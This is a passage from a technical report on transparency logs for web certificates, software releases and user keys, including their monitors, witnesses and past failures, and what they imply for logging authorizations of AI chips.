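Cloudflare reported in April 2025 that the logs had recorded more than 17 billion certificates since 2013. Cloudflare's main log for that year received about six million submissions and 33 million read requests a day. The volume will keep growing as certificates expire sooner. Their maximum lifetime was 398 days in 2025, and Cloudflare describes a plan to reduce it to as little as 47 days by March 2029. A site that needed one certificate a year would then need about eight.

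Very few organisations run these logs. In April 2025, Cloudflare counted six log operators, including itself. Treitz's more recent comparison lists seven trusted operators for Chrome and Firefox, and eight for Safari. Based on figures that Meiklejohn and colleagues collected in February 2022, Google's logs held about 73 percent of the 10.5 billion entries in the logs then in use, counting duplicates.

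Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, tracked which logs' promises appear in new certificates. Let's Encrypt seemed to be the only certificate authority that spread its certificates evenly over the available logs. The others mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. All three companies also run certificate authorities, and Google makes Chrome and chooses which logs it accepts. A log meant to restrain powerful key holders would need to keep these roles further apart.

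Cost is one reason for the small number of operators. Aas wrote in 2025 that Let's Encrypt's annual cloud bill for its logs was approaching seven figures. Each log held seven to ten terabytes in a database, even though each covered only a six-month period. Readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the database. Limiting their download speed protected the log but slowed the monitors that were supposed to catch false certificates.

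Chrome requires each of a log's services to be available at least 99 percent of the time over any 90 days. Slides on transparency.dev summarize the standard for log contents as "100% Correctness". Even a single bit flipped by faulty hardware can force a log to be retired.

### Static logs

The older logs are expensive to run, partly because they calculate a separate answer to each request. A reader can ask for any range of entries or for a proof about any certificate, so the operator needs a large, fast database. In 2023, Filippo Valsorda proposed a cheaper design, the static log. The operator divides the tree into small files, called tiles, that each hold up to 256 entries or hashes. A full tile never changes, so ordinary file storage can serve it and other computers can keep copies. Readers download the tiles they need and build the proofs themselves. A log that records three authorizations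 a week would fill only three tiles of entries in five years and start a fourth.

Static logs also remove most of the delay between promise and inclusion. The operator holds each submission for a second or two while adding it to the tree, then returns a promise that includes the entry's position. Anyone who has the promise can use this position to fetch the right tile. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set a maximum merge delay of one minute for these logs. Joe DeBlasio, an engineer on the Chrome team, explained that the limit is not zero because an operator might assign an entry its position slightly before the public can download it.

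Let's Encrypt planned to stop adding certificates to its older logs in November 2025 and to shut them down at the end of February 2026. By late 2025, almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 used the new static format. The change was gradual because the new software might fail and some monitors could not yet read the new format. Chrome therefore continued to require at least one promise from an older log. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* to drop this requirement, but a participant in Valsorda's discussion wrote in April 2026 that Apple still had it.

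Such a change would be much harder for a log of chip authorizations. Website logs kept their original format for about 12 years before browsers accepted a second one, which browser makers could introduce through ordinary software updates. A check built into a chip's wiring would have to use the same format for the chip's whole life.

The speed of these logs also helps to judge designs for logging per-chip licences. Cloudflare's log for 2025 was handling about 70 submissions a second. The company's first static prototype managed only 20 to 30, but grouping submissions raised this to more than 500. Logging every licence for a million chips would require roughly 23,000 entries a second, far beyond either system. Logging one root per chip at each renewal would require only about 23 a second, which an ordinary certificate log could handle.

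### Making the log part of the certificate

Merkle Tree Certificates, the draft standard in which a certificate authority logs a certificate before it can be used, would go further than static logs. The main reason for the change is that quantum-resistant signatures are large. A certificate with two promises carries at least three signatures, which now take up as little as 192 bytes in total but would take up 7,260 bytes with the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44. The logs would grow too, because they store a public key and a signature for every certificate.

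In the draft by Benjamin and colleagues, each authority runs its own log, and some of the organisations that countersign its tree heads also keep full copies of the log. An entry contains a hash of the site's public key instead of the key itself, and has no signature of its own. Browsers could receive certain tree heads in advance, and a site could then send those browsers a certificate with an inclusion proof and no signatures. Benjamin and colleagues work at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, a company that operates logs. The April 2026 version of the draft was still a work in progress.

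A key holder for AI chips could run a log in the same way, provided independent witnesses had to countersign it. Under the draft, an authority that signs a tree head certifies that it issued every entry in the tree. A similar rule for chip authorizations would stop a key holder from later claiming that a log operator had inserted an authorization.

The draft also lets operators delete certificates that expired long ago. This makes sense for websites, because browsers no longer accept those certificates. It would be a mistake for chip authorizations, since investigators may want to know years later who broke a pause. A log of weekly authorizations would also be small enough that operators wouldn't need to delete old entries to save space.

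### Do monitors find every certificate?

A log can contain a false certificate for a site without the site's owner ever knowing. To find it, someone has to download the log entries and pick out the ones for that site, which few owners can do themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018 an owner would have had to download at least 28 gigabytes a day. Most owners who monitor therefore rely on services that search the logs for them.

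Li and colleagues tested five services that monitor certificate logs: crt.sh, Censys, SSLMate, and those run by Google and Facebook. They obtained 102 certificates for websites they controlled. Four services returned all of them within eight hours. Facebook's was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

They then searched for certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites and 5,000 chosen at random from the rest of the top million. Nobody had a complete list of these certificates, so they combined the results of all five services and counted how many each had missed. For the most popular sites, the services missed between 12.6 and 52.3 percent of the certificates. They missed a much smaller share for less popular sites. Censys, for example, missed at most 1 percent in any of the other groups.

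A few sites with very large numbers of certificates heavily affect these percentages. Four of the 1,000 most popular sites had more than 30,000 certificates each, so a service that limited large searches could miss many certificates and still return complete results for most sites. SSLMate missed 47.1 percent of the certificates but returned complete results for 818 of the 982 sites that had any.

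In Kimura's mailing-list thread *Reliability of Monitors* (2023), Ayer disputed the findings about his company. He wrote that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He said they had also counted as missing some certificates that browsers would not accept, and precertificates that SSLMate omits on purpose when it returns the final certificate. According to Ayer, they could not show him any missing certificate that met the browsers' rules. He has a commercial interest and the researchers did not reply in the thread, but his objections are specific and he offered to publish the emails.

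*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, partly supports him. The team searched six services every day for 52 days in early 2020, using almost 4,000 websites with about 964,000 different certificates between them. This time they tried to find out why each certificate was missing. The last column of the table leaves out certificates that a service missed because of a processing delay, a limit on results, a log it did not cover, or an error it reported to the user.

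| Service | Missed in 2018, top 1,000 sites | Missed at least once in 2020 | Missed in 2020 because of bugs or unknown causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Entrust | Not tested | 64.5% | 8.1% |

Most of SSLMate's missing certificates in 2020 came from searches that ended with an error message, so users could see the failure and try again. Facebook's service lost or repeated certificates when results ran over several pages. This fault was more dangerous because users had no reason to suspect that their list was incomplete.

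An attacker could also exploit such faults. Entrust's service was case-sensitive, although browsers ignore case in domain names. A false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would work against Facebook's users, but would not appear when Facebook searched for its name in lowercase.

Delays were also common. Sun and colleagues found that almost all logs published certificates within minutes, but the search services could take days to show them. Almost all the certificates that SSLMate and Google returned late appeared within two days. Censys took up to 15 days, and Entrust returned some certificates only after 51 days.

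Both studies are dated, because Google has suspended its search service and the measurements were made before static logs. They still show that people who depend on a log can get incomplete answers even when the log itself works perfectly. Sun and colleagues propose "watchers", which would regularly compare the results of different monitors, because the original design gives no one the job of checking the monitors.

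More recent evidence suggests that only specialists try to keep complete copies. In December 2025, Ayer said that SSLMate's 51-terabyte database held the contents of every certificate log. Cloudflare names crt.sh, Censys, SSLMate's Cert Spotter and its own Merkle Town among the monitors that can read static logs, though they may not all keep complete copies. Even a large organisation can fall behind. In Valsorda's discussion in April 2026, John Schanck wrote that Mozilla's system for tracking cancelled certificates was struggling to keep up with several older logs run by DigiCert, Google and TrustAsia, but handled static logs much more easily.

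### How often browsers check the promises

A browser could ask for an inclusion proof to check that a log operator kept its promise to log a certificate, but the request would reveal which website a person was visiting. Meiklejohn and colleagues surveyed proposals for checking these promises without this loss of privacy and found serious limitations. Many explained how a browser could privately ask whether a certificate was in the log, but not how it could privately report one that was missing.

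Chrome checks only a small sample. At first, the sample came only from people who had turned on Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional security setting, according to DeBlasio's *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (2021). Chrome later extended the checks to people with the default setting (DeBlasio, *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, 2023). For default-setting users, the browser sends a query meant to hide which promise it is checking among several others. It sends Google the certificate and the site's name only if Google does not recognize a promise it should know. People who have turned Safe Browsing off do not take part.

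Chrome's engineers gave more details in Lehmkuhl's *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (2024), an exchange with Ryan Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT. The browser selects about one connection in 10,000, and the engineers expect most users to make few checks or none. This has been enough to catch a log that missed its deadline for many certificates, but one attack on a few people would probably escape. If a victim connects to a false site n times and each connection has an independent chance of selection, the probability of at least one check is:

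1 − 0.9999^n

For 100 connections, this is about 1 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because Chrome keeps a record of the promises it has already considered and does not consider them again. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the system was not effective against a targeted attack but worked for finding accidental failures.

This limits Treitz's result that auditing removes the need to assume an honest log, because the auditor can only act on promises that reach it, and most do not. Lehmkuhl also noted that most web traffic goes to a few popular sites, which makes it easier to guess which site a person visited. By his calculation, Chrome's query often hides the real site among only two plausible ones. More frequent checks would therefore reduce users' privacy further.

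AI chips that all used the same authorization would not face this trade-off, so every chip could check every time.

### Who would read a log of authorizations

A log of weekly signatures would also avoid most of the problems with searching, because anyone could download and read the whole record without trusting a search service. In five years it would receive as many submissions as Cloudflare's 2025 log received in about 11 seconds. The advantage shrinks with per-chip licences. Even if the log itself held only one root every 12 hours, monitors would need to download about 32 gigabytes a day to see the licences for a million chips. This is slightly more than the amount Li and colleagues thought was impractical for an ordinary website owner in 2018.

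It is less clear who would have a strong reason to read the log. Certificate Transparency works partly because website owners know which certificates they ordered and are harmed directly if somebody else gets one for their site. This gives them a reason to check the log even if they do not care about the honesty of certificate authorities in general.

A key holder would have a similar interest in spotting signatures that a thief made with its key. But this monitoring would not expose a key holder that misused its own key, because no one else would be checking its signatures.

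Companies that own chips, and governments, would have the most direct interest in refusals. An owner whose chips had stopped could look up its request and see who had failed to answer. It would also want to know whether a competitor had been treated better, though a log that hid other owners' identities would make this hard to check.

During a pause, anyone who had shut down their chips would want to know whether others were still running theirs. Rival companies and states would therefore have the motive and the money to look for an improper authorization. They would know from the announcement of the pause that no authorization should exist for that week, so they would not need the private knowledge that a website owner has.

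Chip owners would have less interest in monitoring the log if the authorization helped them as well. If the key holders quietly resumed signing before the agreed safety work was finished, and published signatures that worked for every chip, all the owners could turn their chips back on and none would have a commercial reason to complain. The general public, who own no such chips and have no entry of their own to look for, would be at risk. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups might watch on the public's behalf, but they would have to persuade others that the key holders had acted wrongly.

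SSLMate can sell monitoring alerts because a very large number of people own websites, while a log of authorizations would have only a few potential customers. Independent monitors might therefore have to be funded through a treaty or law. Chrome does similar work on a small scale when it checks log operators. Its security engineers take turns investigating problems and aim to respond within 24 hours. Storing a log of weekly signatures would cost almost nothing, so the money would go to people who could judge whether a new rule was justified or whether a pause had ended too soon.

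## Logs of software releases and of users' keys

Binary transparency applies the same kind of log to software. The maker of a program or device enters a hash of every release in a public log, and a device or installation tool accepts a release only with proof that its hash is there. Without this check, a thief who had stolen a phone maker's signing key, or a maker that wanted to spy on one customer, could sign a special version of the software and send it to that customer's phone alone, which would install it because the signature was valid. If the phone also checked the log, it would refuse the special version until its hash was public, which would leave a public record of a release that no other customer had received.

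Logs of software releases are closer to compute authorization than logs of web certificates are. Many authorities sign certificates, and a busy certificate log takes in millions a day. A device maker is usually the only signer of its own software, it issues few releases, and its devices can refuse releases it did not log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* advises newcomers not to think about Certificate Transparency when learning how these newer logs work. In the newer logs, the operator makes the entries itself, and the user's software checks proof that an entry is in the log, whereas a browser accepts a promise that the log will include it.

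However, software is harder to judge than an authorization. An authorization for a paused week is obviously wrong, but a program's hash doesn't show what the program does, and even someone who has the program may need weeks to find a backdoor in it.

### Four logs in service

| Log | What it records | Who checks it | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | Name, version and hash of each public module version | The standard download command | The download stops |
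| Sigstore's Rekor | Signatures on software, with the signer's key or certificate | The verification tool of whoever installs the software | The tool reports an error, and the installer's own rules decide what happens |
| Google's Pixel log | Hashes of official phone software | An owner or researcher, by hand | Nothing happens automatically |
| Apple's log for Private Cloud Compute | Hashes of the software on Apple's AI servers | The user's device, before it sends a request | The device sends nothing to that server |

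Modules in Go, a programming language developed at Google, are packages of reusable code, and most authors do not sign them. Google runs a mirror that fetches each version over an ordinary encrypted connection, and the checksum database records the hash of what arrived. The database therefore can't prove that the code came from its author. It ensures that everyone who downloads a given version gets the same code, so an attacker cannot give one company a doctored copy without giving it to everyone. As Valsorda points out, the check protects all Go users without any author having to look after a key. Developers can turn it off, and must do so for private code.

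Rekor is part of Sigstore, a project that provides free signing tools for open-source software. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the log exists "so that a signature cannot be produced and then hidden". A log of chip authorizations would serve the same purpose. The guarantee holds only for people whose tools require proof that a signature was logged. In October 2025 Sigstore released a second version of Rekor, built from static tiles like the newer certificate logs, and it enabled witnessing in an update the next month. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says the project is distributing the new log's public key through its update system, so upgraded tools will recognize the log automatically. A chip with the log's key built into its wiring could not switch logs this way.

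A sound rule can fail in the code that applies it, as happened in one of Sigstore's software libraries. The library let users require proofs from several logs, so that they would not have to trust any single log. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), a security notice published that July, versions before 1.2.0 counted entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement by itself. The pseudocode for flexHEG updates avoids this mistake by skipping any signer it has already counted. Sigstore's developers could fix the flaw with a new release, but the same mistake in a chip's wiring would be permanent.

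Google's Pixel log corresponds to the simplest arrangement for authorizations, in which signers promise to log everything but the device checks only signatures. When a Pixel phone starts, it verifies that its software carries a valid Google signature but does not consult the log. A suspicious owner can connect the phone to a computer, read out the hash and look for it in the log with tools that Google provides. Someone who stole Google's key could therefore run unlogged software on a phone until its owner checked the log.

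Apple's system comes closest to a chip that rejects unlogged authorizations. Private Cloud Compute is the group of servers that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Hardware in each server signs a statement of which software the server is running. The phone checks this statement against Apple's public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple also promises to publish the software for outside researchers within 90 days of logging it. Users may therefore depend for up to three months on a release that outsiders cannot yet study, although its hash is public.

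The log checks in Apple's phones and Go's download command protect the person who controls the device, so that person wants them to work. The owner of an AI chip during a pause may want the check to fail. Experience with software logs is therefore good evidence that devices can check a log routinely, but weak evidence that the check would withstand an owner with a laboratory who is trying to defeat it.

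### A malicious release, correctly logged

In February 2025 the security company Socket reported a counterfeit Go module that had been available since November 2021. The genuine module, a small database called BoltDB, was at github.com/boltdb/bolt. The counterfeit was at github.com/boltdb-go/bolt and contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on a victim's computer.

The attacker waited until Google's mirror had stored the malicious version, then changed the version label on GitHub to point to clean code. A developer who inspected the project on GitHub saw nothing wrong, but the mirror kept supplying the backdoor.

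The log worked as intended throughout. The checksum database records every version the mirror encounters, so it held the counterfeit's name and hash, and anyone who downloaded the module got a valid proof for it. The log even helped keep the malicious version in circulation. If the mirror had started to supply the clean code under the same version number, Go's download command would have rejected that code because its hash didn't match the one in the log.

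Monitoring might have exposed the counterfeit if somebody had compared the logged hash with the code on GitHub and noticed the mismatch, or had searched for names that resembled popular modules. The services that Valsorda mentions, gopherwatch and Source Spotter, notify people about new versions of modules they follow. BoltDB's developers would not have discovered the counterfeit by following their own module, because the counterfeit had a different name.

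A log of weekly authorizations would be easier to monitor because it would have only a few signers and no lookalike names. The closer parallel is a flexHEG rule that is properly signed and logged but quietly favours one state. Such a rule could stay in force for years if nobody outside the group of signers read it.

### Logging every use of a key

Sigsum, a free transparency-log system, records signatures without storing the software they apply to. It works in nearly the way a log of authorizations would need to. A developer signs the hash of a release and submits the signed hash to the log, and users' tools reject the release unless they also receive a proof of logging with enough countersignatures from witnesses. Rudberg (2026) explains in *Named policies for Sigsum* that every signature users would accept must therefore be public, and that a developer who finds one they did not make can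 start to respond. Developers of the encryption tool age and of GNU inetutils, a collection of network programs, already publish such proofs with their releases.

These logs are small. Slides from KTH, a Swedish university, show an example proof from a log that had 5,057 entries in April 2025. Buterin's scheme would take more than 30 years to produce that many signatures.

Debian, which distributes a widely used version of Linux, may adopt a similar approach. Participants in a 2025 meeting on transparency logs discussed recording every binary package. In their notes on the Debian Wiki, they suggested that this might be unnecessary if Debian logged each signing of its release files (the signed lists that let users verify packages), "making key usage detectable". They wanted several witnesses and more than one log, in case one failed.

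The tools for reading these logs are less mature than the tools for writing to them. According to the manual distributed by Debian, Sigsum's monitoring program is a work in progress that does not verify witnesses' countersignatures and keeps no record between runs. A dishonest log operator could exploit both gaps. Users' tools would require a countersigned tree head, but the operator could show the monitor a different version of the log, signed only by the operator. The key's owner would then miss a rogue signature that users were accepting. A monitor for chip authorizations would have to require the same countersignatures as the chips do. Otherwise, even with witnesses, an operator could show the public a different log from the one shown to the chips.

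### Logs of users' keys

Key transparency is the closest working model for recording key changes. When Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, her phone usually gets Bob's public key from the messaging service. A dishonest service could send its own key instead, read the message, encrypt it again with Bob's real key and pass it on without either of them noticing. With key transparency, the service has to enter each user's key in a log, and Alice's phone accepts a key only with proof that it is the logged one. Bob's phone can then check his entries for any key that it did not create. Apple, WhatsApp and Signal have all deployed versions of this.

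Valsorda built a small example, a directory in which people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. The log, including its privacy features and witnesses, took fewer than 500 lines of code. A plain log would have published every user's address. Hashing the addresses would not have hidden them for long, because attackers could guess them, just as they could guess the serial numbers of chips.

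Valsorda's solution is a verifiable random function, which works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can calculate but anyone can check. Each entry is the function's output for the user's email address, followed by a hash of the user's public key. The server gives Bob the output for his address and a proof that it is correct. Bob can then search the log for all entries that start with that output.

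Labelling chip owners with a verifiable random function would improve on hiding them behind a new random number in each entry. The function gives an owner the same label every time, so the owner can find every licence and refusal under it. With random numbers, an owner could recognize only the entries whose numbers it had received, and would miss any that the authorizer made in its name without telling it. However, rivals can count the entries under each label, and may guess whose label it is from the size and timing of the activity.

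The example also shows why a record of key changes should contain the keys themselves. The log holds only hashes of users' keys, so the server has to keep the originals and supply them to anyone checking an address. If it loses one, Valsorda writes, readers cannot tell whether the key is lost or the server is hiding a malicious one. He hashes the keys because anyone can submit one, and a prankster could otherwise permanently add an offensive message to the log by disguising it as a key. A log of chip authorizers would have only a few known contributors, so there would be little reason to hash their keys.

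How a user learns of an unexpected key change depends on the service. In Valsorda's directory, a user has to run a command that lists every key logged for an address. He notes that a complete system would also need outside services to read the log and send email alerts. Apple's version for iMessage, introduced in 2023, runs checks in the background and shows a warning when something does not match, but users have to turn it on. WhatsApp added its check that same year to the screen that shows a chat's encryption details, so it helped people who opened that screen.

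There seem to be no public figures on how often ordinary users make these checks. Most probably never make one deliberately, so automatic checks matter more. But a few careful users can deter a service from replacing keys on a large scale, because the service cannot easily tell who will check. If each user has a 1 percent chance of noticing a false key, an attack on 100 people has a 63 percent chance of discovery, compared with 1 percent for an attack on one person.

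Messaging users also have to interpret a warning that someone's key has changed. Most key changes are harmless, since people replace their phones and reinstall applications. Bob knows whether he has bought a new phone, but Alice can't tell from the log whether he has or someone is impersonating him. An authorizer of AI chips would change its keys rarely, could announce each change in advance, and would have staff assigned to compare the log with its own records. If three of five key holders voted to remove the other two, the excluded holders would know at once that they had not agreed, and they could show everyone else the log as evidence. If all five colluded in a change, the public could not tell from the log that they had.

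Some key directories arrange entries by user so that a phone can quickly find the latest key. Someone must then verify that each update preserves the earlier entries, which is a more demanding check than a witness performs. Slides from a 2024 meeting of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, list this check as an auditor's job and describe Plexi, a Cloudflare system that acts as both auditor and witness. A log of authorizers' keys would have so few entries that it could stay in chronological order, and readers could download all of it.

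### Public witnesses in 2026

A witness needs few resources to run, because it has to store only the latest tree head of each log it follows. The Witness Network, an open project, publishes lists of logs that participating witnesses add automatically. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that one of the company's witnesses handled 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second in a load test. Capacity is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle, but in 2026 too few independent organisations were prepared to guarantee a reliable service.

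| Operator | Witnesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TrustFabric, a team at Google | Development and staging witnesses | Production witness not ready as of April 2026 |
| TrustFabric | 15 ArmoredWitness devices | Held by custodians around the world, under one operator |
| IPng Networks | Testing and staging witnesses | Production witness had no launch date as of November 2026 |
| Geomys | Staging witness | Runs the latest development software |
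| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | One each | Included in Sigsum's first production policy |

Staging systems are for testing, and their operators promise little. Failures of Google's staging witness do not page an engineer, according to transparency.dev. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs". An hour without countersignatures may be tolerable for a website or a download tool, but AI chips that stop by default would need witnesses with staff on call, or authorizations logged far enough ahead to cover an outage.

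The number of machines also overstates the number of independent witnesses. Sigsum's production policy uses witnesses from three companies, but Rudberg acknowledges that all three have the same parent company. Different custodians hold the 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which makes it harder to coerce one group of people into stopping them all. Yet Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes TrustFabric as the single organisation whose reputation backs the network. If one team supplies the software for all 15 devices, a mistake or a secret order could affect every device at once and so defeat even a quorum of ten.

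Only some logs require countersignatures. Sigsum's tools and the tool for Valsorda's directory reject a proof without enough countersignatures from the chosen list of witnesses. An earlier network, which ran TrustFabric's software, followed a wider range of logs, including those for Go, Sigstore and Android. It could detect a rewritten history, but a countersignature stops a user from accepting a secret version of a log only if the user's software requires it.

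Valsorda's directory requires countersignatures from two of three witnesses, run by TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys, which also runs the directory. One dishonest witness is therefore enough for a split view. Geomys could have its own witness sign two versions of the log, then get TrustFabric's signature on one and Mullvad's on the other. Requiring signatures from both outside witnesses would prevent this, though either could then stop the log by going offline. The risk of a split view is modest for a demonstration like this one, which also uses a TrustFabric witness intended only for testing. But a log meant to restrain a key holder should not count the key holder's own witness toward the quorum.

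Valsorda suggests that logs with strict uptime requirements could accept signatures from any three of ten operators. Each operator would have several machines, any of which could sign for it. This would make outages unlikely, but the quorum is too small to prevent split views. An honest operator could also endorse two conflicting versions if its machines did not share a record of what they had signed.

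Operators of public witnesses do not promise to run them for as long as a chip lasts. IPng Networks has promised to support its testing and staging witnesses until December 2029 and to replace their keys every year. A download tool can receive the new keys in an update, but if a chip made at the end of 2026 had a witness's key in its wiring, the key would be out of date within a year and the witness might be gone after three. Rudberg describes a partial remedy in which Sigsum never changes a published list of witnesses but issues a new list under a new name, and old proofs remain valid under the old list. A similar rule would let historians and courts check old authorizations, but chips would still need a way to receive the new list.

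### AI audit records without outside witnesses

Several research projects in 2026 used hash trees and signed records to log what AI systems did or what a policy filter allowed. They did not log the use of authorization keys, but in both cases it matters who can rewrite the record, and in three of the projects an insider can.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that records the decisions of a policy filter on requests to an AI model. Many systems answer first and save the record afterwards, so a crash in between erases the evidence. The prototype can instead wait until the record is on disk, then return a signed receipt with a sequence number. On the test computer, waiting reduced the prototype's speed from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. The slower rate would still be more than enough for a log that received one entry each time a chip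 renewed its licence. A million chips renewing twice a day would produce about 23 entries a second.

Anyone who keeps such a receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record, which would be useful to a chip owner whose request for a licence went unanswered. But Beshane acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key could maintain two histories, or leave out records before the system seals them into a signed tree, and that detecting this would take outside witnesses or users who compare what they have seen.

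PunkGo, Zhang's system for recording what AI agents do on a user's own computer, protects its log from the agents but not from the computer's administrator. An administrator can stop the program, alter the stored events and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer the administrator is usually the user, so the log can help a user find out what an agent did but is weak evidence to anyone else. The design allows for comparing tree heads with outsiders, but Zhang has not implemented this.

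*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs and checks each request a language model makes to an outside tool, such as a medical database. In tests with up to 50,000 requests, the system rejected more than 98.7 percent of those that were expired, malformed, repeated or against policy. It logs a request only after accepting it, so a log entry is not a condition for running the tool. The security analysis treats undetected tampering with the log as no easier than breaking the hash function, which is true for an outsider but not for an operator who controls the log and can rebuild the tree and sign a new root. The analysis also excludes insiders and compromised auditors, the people whom a log of authorizations would exist to check.

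Adding witnesses to such systems can be easy. Valsorda's directory needed only 43 new lines of code, and PunkGo already uses a tree-head format that public witnesses can read. But the operator has to submit each tree head to the witnesses, and the people who rely on the records have to reject tree heads that lack countersignatures. An operator with something to hide will not submit them unless a customer, a regulator or a device requires countersignatures.

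## Incident reports: logs that broke, warnings missed, penalties imposed

There is a long public record of certificate log failures. When a log breaks, its operator, browser engineers and the people who run monitors discuss the fault on open mailing lists, usually within days. Other reports describe certificate authorities that signed something they should not have, and the penalties they faced.

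### A stolen key and a flipped bit

On the evening of 2 May 2020, an attacker broke into the servers behind CT2, a certificate log run by DigiCert. DigiCert's Rowley (2020) announced the break-in the next day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The attacker had used a flaw in Salt, a program for managing groups of servers. When DigiCert set up this old log, Salt's control server had to be reachable from the public internet, and anyone who took it over could get the key that signed the log's promises. DigiCert doubted that this had happened, because the attacker was openly running other programs on the servers and did not seem to know what they could access. But the company had no proof that the key was safe, so it treated the key as stolen and stopped accepting entries.

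A thief with the log's signing key could have signed promises to log certificates that never entered the log. Stealing the key would achieve less against AI chips that require an inclusion proof and witness countersignatures, because the thief would also need enough witnesses to cooperate.

O'Brien (2020), an engineer on the Chrome team, announced in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome would retire the log on 19 May. A retired log's earlier promises still count towards the number that a certificate needs, but at least one promise must come from a log in good standing. O'Brien ruled out removing the log altogether because millions of certificates would have stopped working. Chrome also kept counting promises that the log had signed in the day or so after the break-in. O'Brien explained that an earlier cut-off would have broken certificates without making users safer.

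This middle option was possible because certificates carry promises from several logs. If AI chips recognized only one log, the scheme's managers would have to choose between trusting a log whose key might have been stolen and stopping every chip.

A single flipped bit ended another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, in the summer of 2021. The tree contained the wrong hash for entry 65,562,066, and DigiCert had already signed a tree head that covered it. In agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Andrew Ayer describes how his monitor found the fault. It downloaded the certificates, recalculated the root and raised an alert at 01:02 UTC on 30 June, when the log had added only about 7,000 more entries. Ayer saw the alert the next morning and reported it. After DigiCert said that one bit had changed, he flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until he found a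 result that was in the tree, which showed that the error was in the lowest bit of the first byte.

DigiCert could not repair the log. It could not find a certificate to match the wrong hash without breaking the hash function, and correcting the hash would have changed a root it had already signed. Google's monitoring had also detected the problem. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, wrote that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, since failing hardware or a cosmic ray can flip a bit. Chrome retired the log on 21 July anyway. By Ayer's count, seven logs had failed before this one, and none of the failures had affected web users.

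Witnesses might not have caught the flipped bit. The hash was already wrong when DigiCert first signed a tree that included it, so a witness that only compared tree heads could have found them consistent and countersigned. Ayer's monitor caught the error because it read the log entries.

Such failures are not rare. DeBlasio (2022) reported in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that several more DigiCert logs had database failures the company could not repair. Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that another would be retired after "unrecoverable errors". A log of weekly AI chip authorizations would be far smaller, and after a fault the operator could copy its few hundred entries into a new log. But chips with the old log's key hardwired could not switch to a new key, and using the old key for both logs would create a split view.

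### Split views that nobody intended

In 2016, Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, mistakenly used the same key for its public log and a test log, so two validly signed trees existed with no consistency proof between them. The explanation was innocent, but Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, argued that nobody should accept it. A dishonest operator could also claim that a conflicting tree head came from a different log, so if that excuse were accepted, conflicting heads would no longer prove anything. A few days later, Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, announced that Chrome would disqualify the log.

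For about two minutes on 28 February 2017, a log run by the security company Venafi showed readers a history that conflicted with the one it had already published. An outage at Amazon's storage service had stopped the log's backups, but the log continued to grow and published a tree head for 90,167 entries. That evening the server automatically restored itself from the last good backup and signed a tree of 90,161 entries, at least one of which differed from the entry already published in that position. Nine monitors received the bad tree head. Venafi says it noticed the problem three minutes after the signing. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) presented the evidence the same day.

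The participants in that discussion disagreed about whether to punish an honest accident. Ben Laurie of Google, a co-author of the Certificate Transparency standard, argued for keeping the log if Venafi could show that it still held every certificate it had promised to include, even if the order had changed. Ayer answered that the system was appealing because software could check it, and that any program that had seen the bad tree head would raise an alarm from then on. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome added that an operator could sign a promise between the two tree heads and then drop the certificate, which nobody could discover by comparing the heads. Chrome disqualified the log. In *Upcoming Log Removal*, Sleevi (2017) praised Venafi for its openness and put the number of affected certificates at under 2,000.

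If Venafi's log had required countersignatures from witnesses, the witnesses would probably have contained the accident by not signing the conflicting tree. Venafi could then have restored the correct data and kept its log.

None of these incident reports documents a deliberate split view or rewrite in a log that browsers trusted. In the summary of a talk about nine years of running a monitor, Ayer writes that checks meant to catch malicious logs have in practice caught innocent mistakes. This is encouraging, but a careful operator would try to make a deception look like a failed backup. Google states in Chrome's rules that it cannot distinguish intentional from accidental violations, so it treats serious ones as the worst kind.

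Such strictness is practical when other logs can take over. It would be much harder to apply to a log that most of the world's AI chips depended on, and its operator would know that.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone could have found the certificates in the public logs, and Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains why the company didn't find them.

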